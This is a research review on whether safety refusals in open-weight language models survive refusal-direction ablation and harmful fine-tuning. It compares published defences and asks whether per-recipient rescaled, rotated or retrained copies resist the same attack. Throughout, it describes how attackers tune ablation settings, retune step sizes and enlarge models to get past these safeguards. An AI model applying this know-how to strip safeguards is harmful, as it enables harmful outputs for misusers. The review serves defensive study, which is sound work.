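Giving Llama 2's system prompt to the edited Qwen 7B lowered its rate only to 75.5%, so the wording of the instructions does not explain the difference. Llama 2 seems to follow such instructions more closely, so its edited models could still decline requests after losing their refusal direction. A weight holder can avoid these refusals by leaving out the system prompt, but they are an early sign that a model can refuse in more than one way.

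### Versions hardened with SEAM and TAR

A closer parallel to per-recipient variants comes from *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, which compares an undefended Llama 3.1 with versions of the same model hardened by SEAM and TAR. Both defences target fine-tuning, so neither developer had prepared for refusal ablation. The researchers recalculated the refusal direction on each version and tested it with harmful requests from a collection called BeaverTails:

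| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success rate before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% |

SEAM gave little protection, while TAR blocked most of the attack. The right-hand column overstates what one edit can do, because the researchers tried up to 96 combinations of layer and strength and counted a request as broken if any of them produced a harmful answer. Strength is how much of the direction the edit subtracts. A strength of 1 removes it exactly, and a higher strength subtracts more than was there.

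Suppose, as an extreme case, that each of 96 edited models answered a different 1% of the requests. Together they would answer 96% of them, though each model would refuse 99%. An attacker could still put every request to all 96 models and keep the best answer, but that is slower and less convenient than having one model that complies.

The researchers therefore also measured smaller budgets, choosing settings either at random or by their success on a separate set of trial requests. These are the BeaverTails results:

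| Version | One random setting | One chosen setting | Ten chosen settings | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 4% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 6% | 15% | 26% |

For SEAM, the only difficulty was finding a setting that worked. Most settings failed, but trial requests were enough to identify one that achieved four fifths of the full rate. An attacker who found it would have a single edited model that answered most harmful requests.

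TAR's best chosen setting, by contrast, reached only 6%, barely above the 5% of requests that the model answered with no attack. The 26% came from many edits that each broke a few requests, so the search found no single edit that worked well. On BeaverTails, ten chosen settings recovered 96% of the full rate for SEAM but 58% for TAR. The reported average of 85% obscures this difference. It also includes two other sets of requests, for which the paper gives conflicting TAR results, so the BeaverTails figures are safer to rely on.

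A larger model does not necessarily need a larger search. Twenty randomly chosen settings recovered about 64% of the full rate on one-billion-parameter models and 66% on eight-billion-parameter models, even though the larger models have twice as many layers to try. A single edit also did little damage to the models' abilities. On a broad exam, the undefended model's score fell from 68% to 67% and SEAM's from 63% to 61.5%, while TAR's rose by one point.

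### How strong is TAR's resistance?

TAR is the clearest case of a defence that resisted ablation, but it protected some models much better than others. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, which tested TAR versions of models with one to two billion parameters, ablation succeeded on 16% of requests for Llama, 26% for Qwen and 76% for Gemma.

A separate experiment used other requests from BeaverTails and a different program to judge the answers. Ablation succeeded on 99% of requests for the undefended Llama 3.1, 98% for SEAM and 83% for TAR. The paper does not explain why TAR's rate was 83% here but 26% in the other experiment. The second program may count vague answers as harmful more often, or the refusals to these requests may have been easier to remove. It is therefore unclear whether ablation defeats about a quarter of TAR's refusals or most of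 them.

The TAR version was also much less capable than the undefended model before any attack, so it may appear safe partly because it cannot give a useful answer.

The researchers suggest another explanation. When they plotted the models' activations after ablation, those for harmful and harmless requests stayed further apart in TAR than in SEAM or the undefended model. They suspect that a model can keep refusing as long as its activations still separate the two kinds of request. If so, TAR may have spread the distinction over several directions, so that removing one leaves the others. But the evidence is only suggestive, because some requests whose activations had moved close to the harmless ones were still refused.

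### When better settings weaken a defence

In a broader comparison, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, applied the same defences to eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and recalculated the refusal direction for each defended model. Three of the defences aim at safety in general. Representation rerouting (RR) trains a model to divert its activations from their usual course on harmful material, latent adversarial training (LAT) trains it to stay safe when its activations are disturbed, and Booster is the fine-tuning defence described earlier.

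The table gives the researchers' results on one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. A classifier from the creators of StrongREJECT scored harm from 0 to 1. In the basic attack, they chose the best layer for each model. In the other attack, a program tuned several settings together.

| Version | Harm after basic ablation | Harm after an automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.80 | 0.85 |
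| RR | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| LAT | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Booster | 0.43 | 0.77 |

Booster nearly halved the harm from the basic attack, and LAT reduced it by a quarter. The automated search removed all of LAT's advantage and most of Booster's. A developer who tested only the basic attack would have greatly overestimated both defences.

The same defence can help some models much more than others. Brugere and colleagues combined average harm, usefulness on ordinary requests and exam performance into one score, where 1 is best. RR raised the score from 0.38 to 0.77 on the smallest Llama and from 0.25 to 0.58 on Mistral 7B, but changed it by no more than about 0.05 on the other six models. Average harm includes results from one attack other than ablation, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer.

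The result on the small Llama looks like real resistance. The combined score is a product of numbers no greater than 1, so a score of 0.77 means average harm was at most 0.23 and the model stayed fairly useful. The Mistral result is weaker because only 62% of the model's answers were coherent. LAT on the small Llama is a clearer case of false safety, since the model had a harm score of 0.003 but also refused 86% of harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues' own defence, which they designed specifically against ablation, did considerably better than any of these.

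### More than one direction

An attacker can also vary the number of directions removed, since one is sometimes too few. Suppose that requests for malware shift a model's activations by (2, 0) compared with harmless requests, while requests for hate speech shift them by (0, 2). With equal numbers of each, the average activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves shifts of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each about 71% of its original length.

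Repeating the calculation on the same mixture would find nothing more, because the two remainders cancel. The attacker has to group the harmful requests by how they shift the activations, then calculate a direction for each group. This is more complicated than a single subtraction, but it still uses only measurements of the copy.

Real refusal directions overlap more than the two shifts in this example. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with crimes to pointing out that a question is incomplete. The directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. If the two shifts in the example had a similarity of 0.5, removing their average direction would leave 50% of each instead of 71%.

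The researchers then removed directions from three chat models. Removing the one calculated from ordinary safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests. The models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities, so those refusals depend partly on something other than that direction. The researchers then changed only the prompts used in the calculation, mixing all 11 kinds of refusal, and removing the resulting single direction suppressed refusal broadly in all three models.

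Adding any of the 11 directions also had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused, though it changed the style of the refusal. Different directions can therefore act on a shared mechanism, so a developer who gives two copies different refusal directions has not necessarily given them different ways of refusing.

Removing more directions is not always more effective. On the undefended Qwen model, Brugere and colleagues measured harm of 0.80 after removing one direction and only 0.20 after an attack that removed several. The number of directions is best treated as another setting that the attacker has to test on each model.

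### Newer models that kept more refusal

If developers were learning to make refusal harder to remove, newer models should resist its removal better than older ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this on five pairs of older and newer releases. Every model got the same limited search for edit settings, with a cap on how far an edit could change the model's predictions on harmless prompts. An automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

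After direction-based removal, the newer model in each pair refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more often than the older one. The 37-point difference, in a pair of OLMo models, is the study's best evidence of resistance to removal. The two originals refused almost equally often, at 83% and 84%, so their starting rates don't explain the difference. In the Mistral pair, the newer original refused 18 points more often than the older one, but after removal both refused about equally often.

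Resistance depended on the method as well as the model, so a model's age alone was a poor guide. Young also tried a kind of edit that does not use a refusal direction, and it left about as much refusal in the newer OLMo model as in the older one. The same kind of edit appeared to work less well on the newer of the two large Qwen models, but that result comes from a single run and may be due to chance.

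Chance strongly affects such comparisons. When Young repeated the searches on the two smallest models with a different random seed, the share of requests refused changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25. Only one comparison, direction-based removal from the OLMo models, showed a difference between releases that clearly exceeded this variation under both ways of estimating it.

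Young did not establish why the newer OLMo model resisted ablation. Later layers may partly restore what the edit removes, or differences in architecture may keep the edit from removing all of the refusal direction. Earlier work on a small OLMo model suggests that training on refusals with more varied openings spreads refusal over more directions. A developer could train a model this way deliberately.

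But Young's searches used one family of methods and a fixed budget, so the refusals that survived them are only an upper limit on what would survive a determined attacker. Other people had already published edited versions of two of the newer models that refused far less than Young's best versions and scored within a point of the originals on tests of ability. One of the two was the newer OLMo model, which had been hard to edit in Young's searches.

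### Copies that differ by chance

None of these comparisons uses variants made for different recipients, but Brugere and colleagues came close. They trained each defence three times on each chat model with different random seeds, then ran the same attacks on all three copies. The copies share a starting model and a type of safeguard but differ in their parameters.

On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary variation between training runs did little to change how well the whole set of attacks worked against the general defences. The standard deviation of the combined score across copies was about 0.005 for RR, 0.02 for Booster and 0.06 for LAT. It was about 0.34 for one defence designed against ablation, which introduces random changes on purpose, but only 54% of the answers from models with that defence were coherent.

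Three copies are a small sample, and a combined score could hide differences in harm that are offset by differences in usefulness. The researchers also chose the best layer for each attacked model, so we can't tell from their results whether the settings found on one copy would have worked unchanged on the other two.

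## Can copies that compute the same function resist the same procedure?

Copies that compute the same function offer little resistance to a procedure that the holder reruns on each one. If a developer reorders or rotates a model's internals, plain gradient descent and refusal ablation work exactly as well as before. Rescaling the weights can slow fine-tuning or make it fail, but in the cases researchers have studied, the attacker can get around this by retuning or, at worst, by training a larger model.

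### Making copies without training

A function-preserving change alters one part of a model and cancels the effect in the next. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, allow several such changes:

- **Reordering** moves neurons to new positions and moves their connections with them.
- **Rotation** turns the list of activations that passes between layers, without changing any lengths or angles, and the next layer's weights turn it back. A matrix that does this is called orthogonal. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing models, relies on the fact that any orthogonal matrix will do.
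- **Rescaling** multiplies one set of weights by a number and divides a matching set by the same number. In an attention layer, which relates each word to the others, the model multiplies "queries" by "keys" and uses only the products. Doubling every query weight and halving every key weight therefore changes nothing.

A developer can reorder the neurons inside a layer but not rotate them, because each neuron passes through a nonlinear function separately. Some models subtract the average activation at each layer, which treats one direction differently from the rest. The developer has to rewrite such a model in an equivalent form before rotating it, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

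The copies take little time to make. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, made a different copy of a model for each user so that the developer could trace a leak. Each change took from three seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model to 106 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter one. Choosing between 16 reorderings at two places in each of 32 layers already gives about 10⁷⁷ possible copies. Fernandez and colleagues did not design the copies to resist tampering, and they warn that a user who knows the method can freely apply the same changes and erase the mark.

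Copies that compute the same function do interfere with finished edits. People often merge two fine-tuned models by adding both sets of weight changes to the model they started from. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) disrupts such merges by reordering neurons and randomly rescaling attention layers. A holder can often put reordered neurons back by matching weights, much as *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) matches parts of related Llama models, so *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses more general matrices in the attention layers. In most of the *Model Unmerging* tests, merging with a protected model cut performance by more than 95%. Even this protection may be reversible, since *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) reports an attack that restored up to 97% of the performance of an ordinary merge.

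Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the resources for much training. Someone running harmful fine-tuning has those resources, and the result of the fine-tuning depends on how a function-preserving change affects the gradient.

### What gradient descent does on a changed copy

In their October 2026 work on removed information, Rosati and colleagues work this out for changes that multiply the parameters by a fixed matrix. Let *w* be the original parameters and *Aw* the copy, where *A* is an invertible matrix. The two compute the same function, so they have the same loss on any training data:

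*L*(*Aw*) = *L*(*w*) for every *w*

Differentiating both sides with respect to *w* gives *A*ᵀ∇*L*(*Aw*) = ∇*L*(*w*), where *A*ᵀ is the transpose of *A*, its rows and columns exchanged. The gradient on the copy is therefore

∇*L*(*Aw*) = *A*⁻ᵀ∇*L*(*w*)

where *A*⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose. One step of gradient descent moves the copy from *Aw*ₜ to

*Aw*ₜ − *ηA*⁻ᵀ∇*L*(*w*ₜ)

To compare this with a step on the original, multiply by *A*⁻¹, which translates the copy's parameters back into the original's:

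*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *ηA*⁻¹*A*⁻ᵀ∇*L*(*w*ₜ)

Training the copy is thus like training the original, except that *A*⁻¹*A*⁻ᵀ multiplies every gradient.

For a reordering, a sign flip or a rotation, the inverse of *A* is its transpose, so *A*⁻ᵀ equals *A* and *A*⁻¹*A*⁻ᵀ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. After any number of steps on the same examples in the same order, the attacked copy is still an exact rearrangement of the attacked original, and the two give the same answers. Harmful fine-tuning that removes refusal from the original in 40 steps also removes it from the copy in 40 steps, with no retuning. This is why the sign-flipped copy in the earlier toy model trained exactly like the original.

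The number of rotations the developer can choose from makes no difference. *TokenMark* (2024), a method for marking ownership of a model, uses reorderings that carry through both the forward computation and the gradients. It counts about 6 × 10⁹⁷ of them for one modest transformer and treats that number as protection against someone restoring the original order. An attacker who fine-tunes the copy doesn't need to restore it.

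A low-rank adapter usually starts from random numbers, so training runs on two rotated copies will not match step by step. But if the random numbers follow a bell curve, rotating them doesn't change their distribution, so plain gradient descent is equally likely to succeed on every rotated copy.

Rescaling, by contrast, changes how fast the parameters train. If the developer multiplies one group of parameters by *α* and divides a matching group by *α*, then *A*⁻¹*A*⁻ᵀ multiplies the first group's gradients by 1/*α*² and the second group's by *α*². With *α* = 4, the first group trains 16 times more slowly and the second 16 times faster.

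This matters only if the attacker trains the rescaled parameters. Rosati and colleagues note that if the rescaling affects only parameters the attacker has frozen, the gradients for the other parameters do not change.

### A rescaled toy copy

The toy model has parameters *a* and *b* and outputs *ab*. It refuses at an output of 1 and complies at 2. Rescaling the copy (1, 1) with *α* = 4 gives (4, ¼), which also outputs 1. The gradient at (4, ¼) is (−¼, −4), so a step of size 0.1 moves the parameters to (4.025, 0.65) and raises the output to 2.616, well past the target of 2. A step one eighth as large, 0.0125, raises the output to about 1.20, almost the same as the 1.21 the original reaches with a step of 0.1.

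| Copy | Step size | Output after one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| (4, ¼) | 0.1 | 2.62 | 1.60 |
| (4, ¼) | 0.05 | 1.81 | 1.96 |
| (4, ¼) | 0.0125 | 1.20 | 1.36 |

At a step size of 0.1, the rescaled copy swings back and forth across the target, but each swing is smaller than the last, so it still reaches it. At 0.05 it comes close to the target in two steps, whereas the original needs seven steps at 0.1 to pass 1.9. The developer has made one step size unsuitable but accidentally made another work very well.

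A larger rescaling factor does break the attack at the old step size of 0.1. The output of the copy (10, 1/10) jumps to 11 after one step, and further steps make it diverge. With a step size of 0.002, the output goes to 1.20, as before. The attacker has to retune the step size, but the copy is still vulnerable and the attack still isn't specific to it.

### Optimizers that depend on the coordinates

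Most people who fine-tune language models use Adam or a similar optimizer instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the parameter's step by the square root of that average, so parameters with small gradients still move a reasonable distance. Reordering the parameters only reorders these averages, and flipping signs doesn't change them because the gradients are squared. Fine-tuning with Adam therefore has exactly the same effect on reordered and sign-flipped copies as on the original.

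Rotation mixes the parameters, which does change Adam's updates. Suppose the gradient for two parameters is (3, 4). Adam's first step moves both by the same amount, whatever the size of their gradients. If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves only the first parameter. Rotated back to the original coordinates, that step is along (3, 4) instead of (1, 1).

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect by training pairs of identical small transformers on an arithmetic task. Before training, Singh applied the same random rotation to the queries and keys of one model in each pair, so both models began by computing the same function. Adam's first step separated them about 10,000 times as much as a tiny random disturbance did, and by the end of training their combined query-key matrices differed by 56%. Under plain gradient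 descent, the paired models continued to match apart from rounding error, as the derivation predicts.

Two models can end up with different weights and still learn equally well. Singh repeated the test with low-rank adapters, rotating the adapter's two matrices against each other. The paired models again diverged at once when trained with Adam, but their losses on new data stayed within 0.05 of each other on the arithmetic task and 0.001 on ordinary text. An attacker who wants a model that complies has no reason to care which of many equally good sets of weights it has.

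Rotation can slow Adam down, though. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch while Adam worked in randomly rotated coordinates. Rotations that mixed all of a model's parameters made training take 16% longer for GPT-2 and 96% longer for an image model. But a developer could not use such a rotation, because mixing parameters from different layers would change the model's function. The rotations available to a developer mix numbers only within a weight matrix. Rotating only the weights leading into the same neuron caused no significant slowdown, and GPT-2 did slightly better. Broader rotations within a layer slowed training somewhat. A rotation fitted to the gradients made training faster than usual.

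None of these experiments measured how long it takes to remove a safeguard. Even a 96% slowdown would only double the cost of an attack that costs tens of dollars. The attacker could also switch optimizers, since Singh shows that several besides plain gradient descent, including the newer Muon, behave the same on rotated copies.

Adam is also less sensitive to rescaling. Its first step changes each parameter by about the step size, however large the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the toy copy moves from (4, ¼) to (4.1, 0.35) and its output becomes 1.44, without the overshoot that plain gradient descent produced.

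### Refusal directions rotate with the model

Refusal ablation uses no gradients, so the question is what happens to the activations. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) includes a proof that each block of a suitably rotated transformer turns a rotated input into a rotated output. If the original's activation at some layer is *h*, the copy's is *Rh*, where *R* is the rotation. This holds for every prompt, so it also holds for the averages:

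*r*(copy) = mean of *Rh* on harmful prompts − mean of *Rh* on harmless prompts = *Rr*

The copy's refusal direction is the original's direction, rotated. If *r* has length 1, removing it from the original leaves *h* − (*r* · *h*)*r*. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the copy's activation lies along its own refusal direction by the same amount, *r* · *h*. Removing that part leaves

*Rh* − (*r* · *h*)*Rr* = *R*[*h* − (*r* · *h*)*r*]

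The result is a rotated version of the original model's edited activation. The later layers process it just as the original's layers process the unrotated version, so the two edited models give the same answers.

The same is true of a permanent edit to the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* multiplies selected weight matrices by *I* − *s* *rr*ᵀ, where *I* is the identity matrix and *s* is the strength of the edit. On a rotated copy, recalculating the direction gives *R*(*I* − *s* *rr*ᵀ)*R*ᵀ, which is the same edit in the new coordinates. A layer and strength that worked on the original will therefore work equally well on the copy, so the attacker does not have to retune them.

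By contrast, a direction taken from the original model would almost certainly fail on a rotated copy. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation usually leaves a direction almost perpendicular to its original orientation, with a cosine similarity of around ±0.016. Removing the original's direction from the rotated copy would therefore leave more than 99.9% of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts.

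Rescaling queries and keys gives even less protection against ablation, because it leaves the activations that pass between layers unchanged. Even a direction taken from another copy would still work.

### Rescaling and apparent resistance

The derivation predicts that rescaling can make a model look more or less resistant to fine-tuning without changing its answers. Rosati and colleagues tested this on two 6.9-billion-parameter models from the Deep Ignorance project. The project's developers had trained one model on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove material about dangerous biology, hoping that an attacker would find the missing knowledge hard to restore.

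The team fine-tuned both models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology using plain gradient descent. They then rescaled the queries and keys to make the filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered one learn more slowly, and repeated the attack with the same step size. Each attack lasted 293 steps, and the results cover three runs with the training questions in different orders.

| Model | Median steps to 60% accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on new questions |
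|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn fast | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Before rescaling, the filtered model looked harder to attack than the unfiltered one. Rescaling the filtered model raised its accuracy on the training questions to the unfiltered model's level. Rescaling the unfiltered model instead made it slower than the filtered one to reach 60% accuracy, even though the unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous material.

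The results don't fully support Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that filtering may add little or no resistance once rescaling is taken into account. On new questions, which better test whether the model has learned the subject, rescaling closed only slightly more than half the gap between the two models. The team also never rescaled the unfiltered model to learn faster, which might have widened the gap again. With only 100 new questions and three runs, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The experiment does establish that the speed of one fixed attack is a poor measure of resistance, because the developer or the attacker can change that speed in a single pass over the weights.

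Smaller experiments showed larger effects. The team trained a tiny language model to forget two news topics, then counted the steps it took to relearn them. Rescaling cut the count from 280 to 25. The team had tried several step sizes on each version, so the gap remained after some retuning. But both versions did best at the largest step size tried, and a wider search might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also uses only a single pair of runs.

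In another of their experiments, retuning the step size cancels the effect completely. They attached a small trainable part to a frozen language model, multiplied its inputs by a scale *s*, and made every version start with identical outputs. At full scale, the median run reached the target accuracy after one step. At one fiftieth of the scale it took 306 steps, and at still smaller scales no run got there within the 500 allowed. Training at scale *s* is exactly equivalent to training at full scale with the step size multiplied by *s*², so dividing the step size by *s*² reproduces the full-scale run and removes the apparent resistance.

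### Making ordinary training diverge

Extreme rescaling can leave the attacker with no usable step size. SpecDef, the defence in the February 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues, does this by raising the curvature of the loss. A weight matrix stretches inputs more in some directions than in others, and its singular values measure how much. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a huge factor and adds layers that keep the model's outputs unchanged.

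A step size above the limit for stable training wrecks the model, and that limit shrinks as the curvature grows. A step size far enough below the limit produces updates too small for the computer's arithmetic to register properly. With a large enough factor, no ordinary step size avoids both problems.

This worked very well against ordinary training. The researchers took a version of Llama 3.1 that had been trained to forget hazardous biology and tried to reteach it the subject at five step sizes, with three runs at each. They also attacked models protected by ten earlier defences, including TAR and RepNoise. At the largest step size, the models with each of these defences reached 60% accuracy in an average of 126 steps or fewer. With SpecDef and a factor of 10,000, every run at every step size diverged, meaning the model became at least twice as bad at predicting ordinary text. Accuracy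 ended at 17 to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

Even with a factor of one billion, SpecDef changed the released model's scores on standard tests by at most one point. Applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes under 15 seconds.

The factor has to be large enough for the task. On harmful requests, at four of the five step sizes, at least one run in three still finished without diverging when the factor was 10,000. A factor of one million stopped every run and left an average harm score of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 for the unprotected model. Small factors can help the attacker by speeding up training, as in the toy model. Changing the optimizer gave the attacker limited help. Muon worked best of the three alternatives tested, but it also diverged in every run once the factor reached 100,000.

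SpecDef therefore does much more than force an attacker to pick a new step size. It is the strongest evidence that a function-preserving change can stop an unmodified procedure. However, all the attacks tested involved training. The added layers restore the activations that SpecDef disturbs, so the refusal direction should be unchanged, and refusal ablation would probably still work.

### What an informed attacker can undo

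Rosati and colleagues prove in the same paper that SpecDef's security is limited, because an informed attacker can restore fast training with a linear increase in the model's size. If *M* is the largest singular value in the protected model, making the model about *k* times larger is enough to reduce that value to the *k*th root of *M*. For example, a value of one million falls to 1,000 in a model twice the size and to 100 in one three times the size.

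This relationship favours the attacker. If the developer squares *M*, the attacker only has to double *k* to get back to the same value. Under standard assumptions, such as limits on input size, the theorem covers SpecDef and any other defence that slows training by raising the curvature through the weights. Rosati and colleagues know of no other way to raise the curvature without limit.

They measured the resources needed for the attack on a chat model with 360 million parameters, which lost its safety training within 10 steps when unprotected. After SpecDef had been applied to every layer, restoring ordinary training required a model about four times larger for a factor of 100,000, six times for one million and ten times for ten million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which a single good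 graphics card can handle. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, a tenfold increase in size would prevent many people from running the attack, but not a well-funded organisation.

Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend such methods for preventing accidental damage to safeguards, but say they give little protection against capable attackers. SpecDef also restricts honest users, because it blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning.

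### Random scales for each recipient

A developer could rescale each recipient's copy differently, but none of these experiments compared copies with independent random scales under attack. Any conclusion about whether this helps is therefore an inference from the mathematics and from tests on single models.

Fernandez and colleagues marked their copies with random scales between 0.1 and 10. By the derivation above, these scales would make some parameters learn up to 100 times faster than in the original, and others up to 100 times slower, under plain gradient descent. With Adam, the difference would be closer to tenfold in either direction. Settings that worked on one copy could easily fail on another, and no single step size would suit every part of a copy. The attacker would therefore face a harder problem than in the toy model, where changing one number was enough.

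Rescaling each copy differently still doesn't make the attack copy-specific. The holder can also apply function-preserving changes, choosing new scales from the copy's own weights without learning which ones the developer picked. A program that does this before training would work on every copy. If the developer gave each copy its own version of SpecDef, with different layers and factors, each holder would need a larger model to restore training, but the method would be the same every time. SpecDef itself, rather than the differences between copies, would make the larger model necessary.

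Random scales would also hinder recipients who want to fine-tune for legitimate reasons. For their own method, Wang and colleagues suggest giving authorised users the secret matrices so that they can restore the original model. But a recipient who can restore an ordinary copy for legitimate training can also use it for harmful fine-tuning.

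## Can each copy be given a differently trained safeguard?

A developer can train copies of a model to refuse in different ways, and some training methods make refusal much harder to remove with the usual calculation. But these methods protect every copy in the same way, so an attacker who gets past one copy's safeguard can probably get past the others with little extra work. None of the studies discussed here tested safeguards that differ from recipient to recipient, so this conclusion is an inference from how the defences work and which attacks defeat them.

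### General and copy-specific resistance

Suppose that an attacker needs *C* hours to find a way of removing the safeguard from one copy, and *c* hours for each further copy. The total for *n* copies is

*C* + (*n* − 1)*c*

A defence that defeats the standard calculation on every copy raises *C*, the time needed to break the first copy. This general resistance doesn't require the copies to differ. Variation helps only if it also keeps *c*, the time needed to break each further copy, high. If *C* is 1,000 hours and *c* is one hour, breaking 100 copies takes 1,099 hours. If every copy took as long as the first, it would take 100,000 hours.

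Studies of defences usually report how often a known attack succeeds on a defended model. This success rate is evidence of general resistance, but it gives almost no information about *c*.

### Separate safety training for each copy

The simplest way to vary the safeguard is to repeat the safety training for each recipient with a new random seed. The copies end up with different parameters, but they share the same original model, training data and training goal, which probably affect how a copy refuses more than the seed does. Repeating only the safety training takes much less compute than training a whole model again, but the total still grows with every recipient, as it did for image classifiers.

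Brugere and colleagues trained general safety defences and INSEP, their own defence against ablation, three times each, and each defence was about equally strong every time. On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, INSEP's combined score for safety and usefulness averaged 0.86, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 across the three copies. Copies with similar scores may still refuse in different ways, and a direction taken from one might well fail on another. But the attacks measured each copy separately, so they did not depend on the copies being alike.

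The same calculation can find refusal even after a different kind of training. Young cites a study of a seven-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer without spreading it over more directions. An attacker who searches every layer would still find it.

### Training refusal to survive ablation

A developer can also simulate ablation during safety training, using a method called ReFAT that Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. For each batch of training examples, the developer calculates the refusal direction from a random sample of harmful and harmless requests, removes that direction from the model's activations on harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The developer repeats the calculation as the model changes, so the model has to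 learn to refuse without whichever direction is currently most prominent.

Yu and colleagues designed ReFAT mainly to defend against malicious prompts. They found that four kinds of jailbreak prompt shift a model's activations away from the refusal direction, much as ablation does, and that restoring the lost component along that direction made most of the prompts fail.

Tests of ReFAT against ablation itself have given mixed results. Young cites a fall in attack success from 53% to 10% on Llama 3 8B. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) measured a larger fall on the same model, from 85% to 4%. But their ReFAT model answered only 60% of harmless questions that look harmful, compared with 95% for the undefended model. An automated search for better edits also raised attack success back to 85%. On a Mistral model, ReFAT lowered the success of basic ablation only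 from 86% to 58%. Brugere and colleagues found even less benefit on their Qwen model, where average harm after basic ablation was 0.73 with ReFAT and 0.80 without it.

*Abliteration-resistant tuning* (ART), from *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, simulates a permanent edit to the weights. The developer calculates a refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. The developer then adjusts the original model so that the edited version becomes less likely to give those answers. The table shows how often ablation succeeded with and without this training:

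| Model | Without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 93% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 1B with SEAM | 80% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 1B with TAR | 76% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM | 98% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with TAR | 83% | 67% |

These reductions range from 16 to 44 percentage points. Three of the six are larger than the 10 to 20% given in the paper's abstract, a figure that also covers attacks that supply the opening words of a compliant answer. Ablation still succeeded at least about half the time on every model. ART also made the ordinary Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

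When Brugere and colleagues tested ART on Qwen, it cut harm after basic ablation from 0.80 to 0.16. An automated search for settings raised harm to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the undefended model. ART therefore protects the model, but much of that protection depends on the attacker using an edit similar to the simulated one.

Young also describes training a model while removing its refusal direction at random, so that it learns to rebuild refusal afterwards. This reportedly cut attack success by about 95%.

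A developer could vary any of these methods by simulating ablation at different layers for different recipients, so each copy might have its own weak layers. But an attacker can automate the search for those layers, since it only requires retuning the same attack.

### Spreading refusal over more words or directions

Chat models usually refuse with a short stock phrase. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this concentrates refusal in one easily removed direction. They trained three models on longer refusals that each contained a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. The training set combined 4,289 of these refusals with 5,711 ordinary questions and answers.

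They then recalculated the refusal direction on each model and chose the one whose removal reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused:

| Model | Ordinary refusals, before and after ablation | Extended refusals, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100%, 21% | 100%, 93% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93%, 15% | 100%, 91% |
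| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94%, 14% | 100%, 97% |

The attack also did more damage to the defended models. On Llama 2, it reduced the share of coherent answers from 100% to 89% and the exam score from 46% to 42%. On the smallest Qwen model, ablation shrank the distance between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 38% with ordinary refusals, but only 13% with extended ones. This supports the idea that extended refusals leave other signals intact after one direction is removed. Abu Shairah and colleagues removed only one direction from each model, so their results do not show how well the defence would withstand an attacker who removes several.

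Longer refusals would be easy to vary. One copy could begin its refusals with background information, another with a legal warning, and a third with a question about the user's purpose. But every copy would still have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and an attacker could use the same prompts to look for that distinction in each copy.

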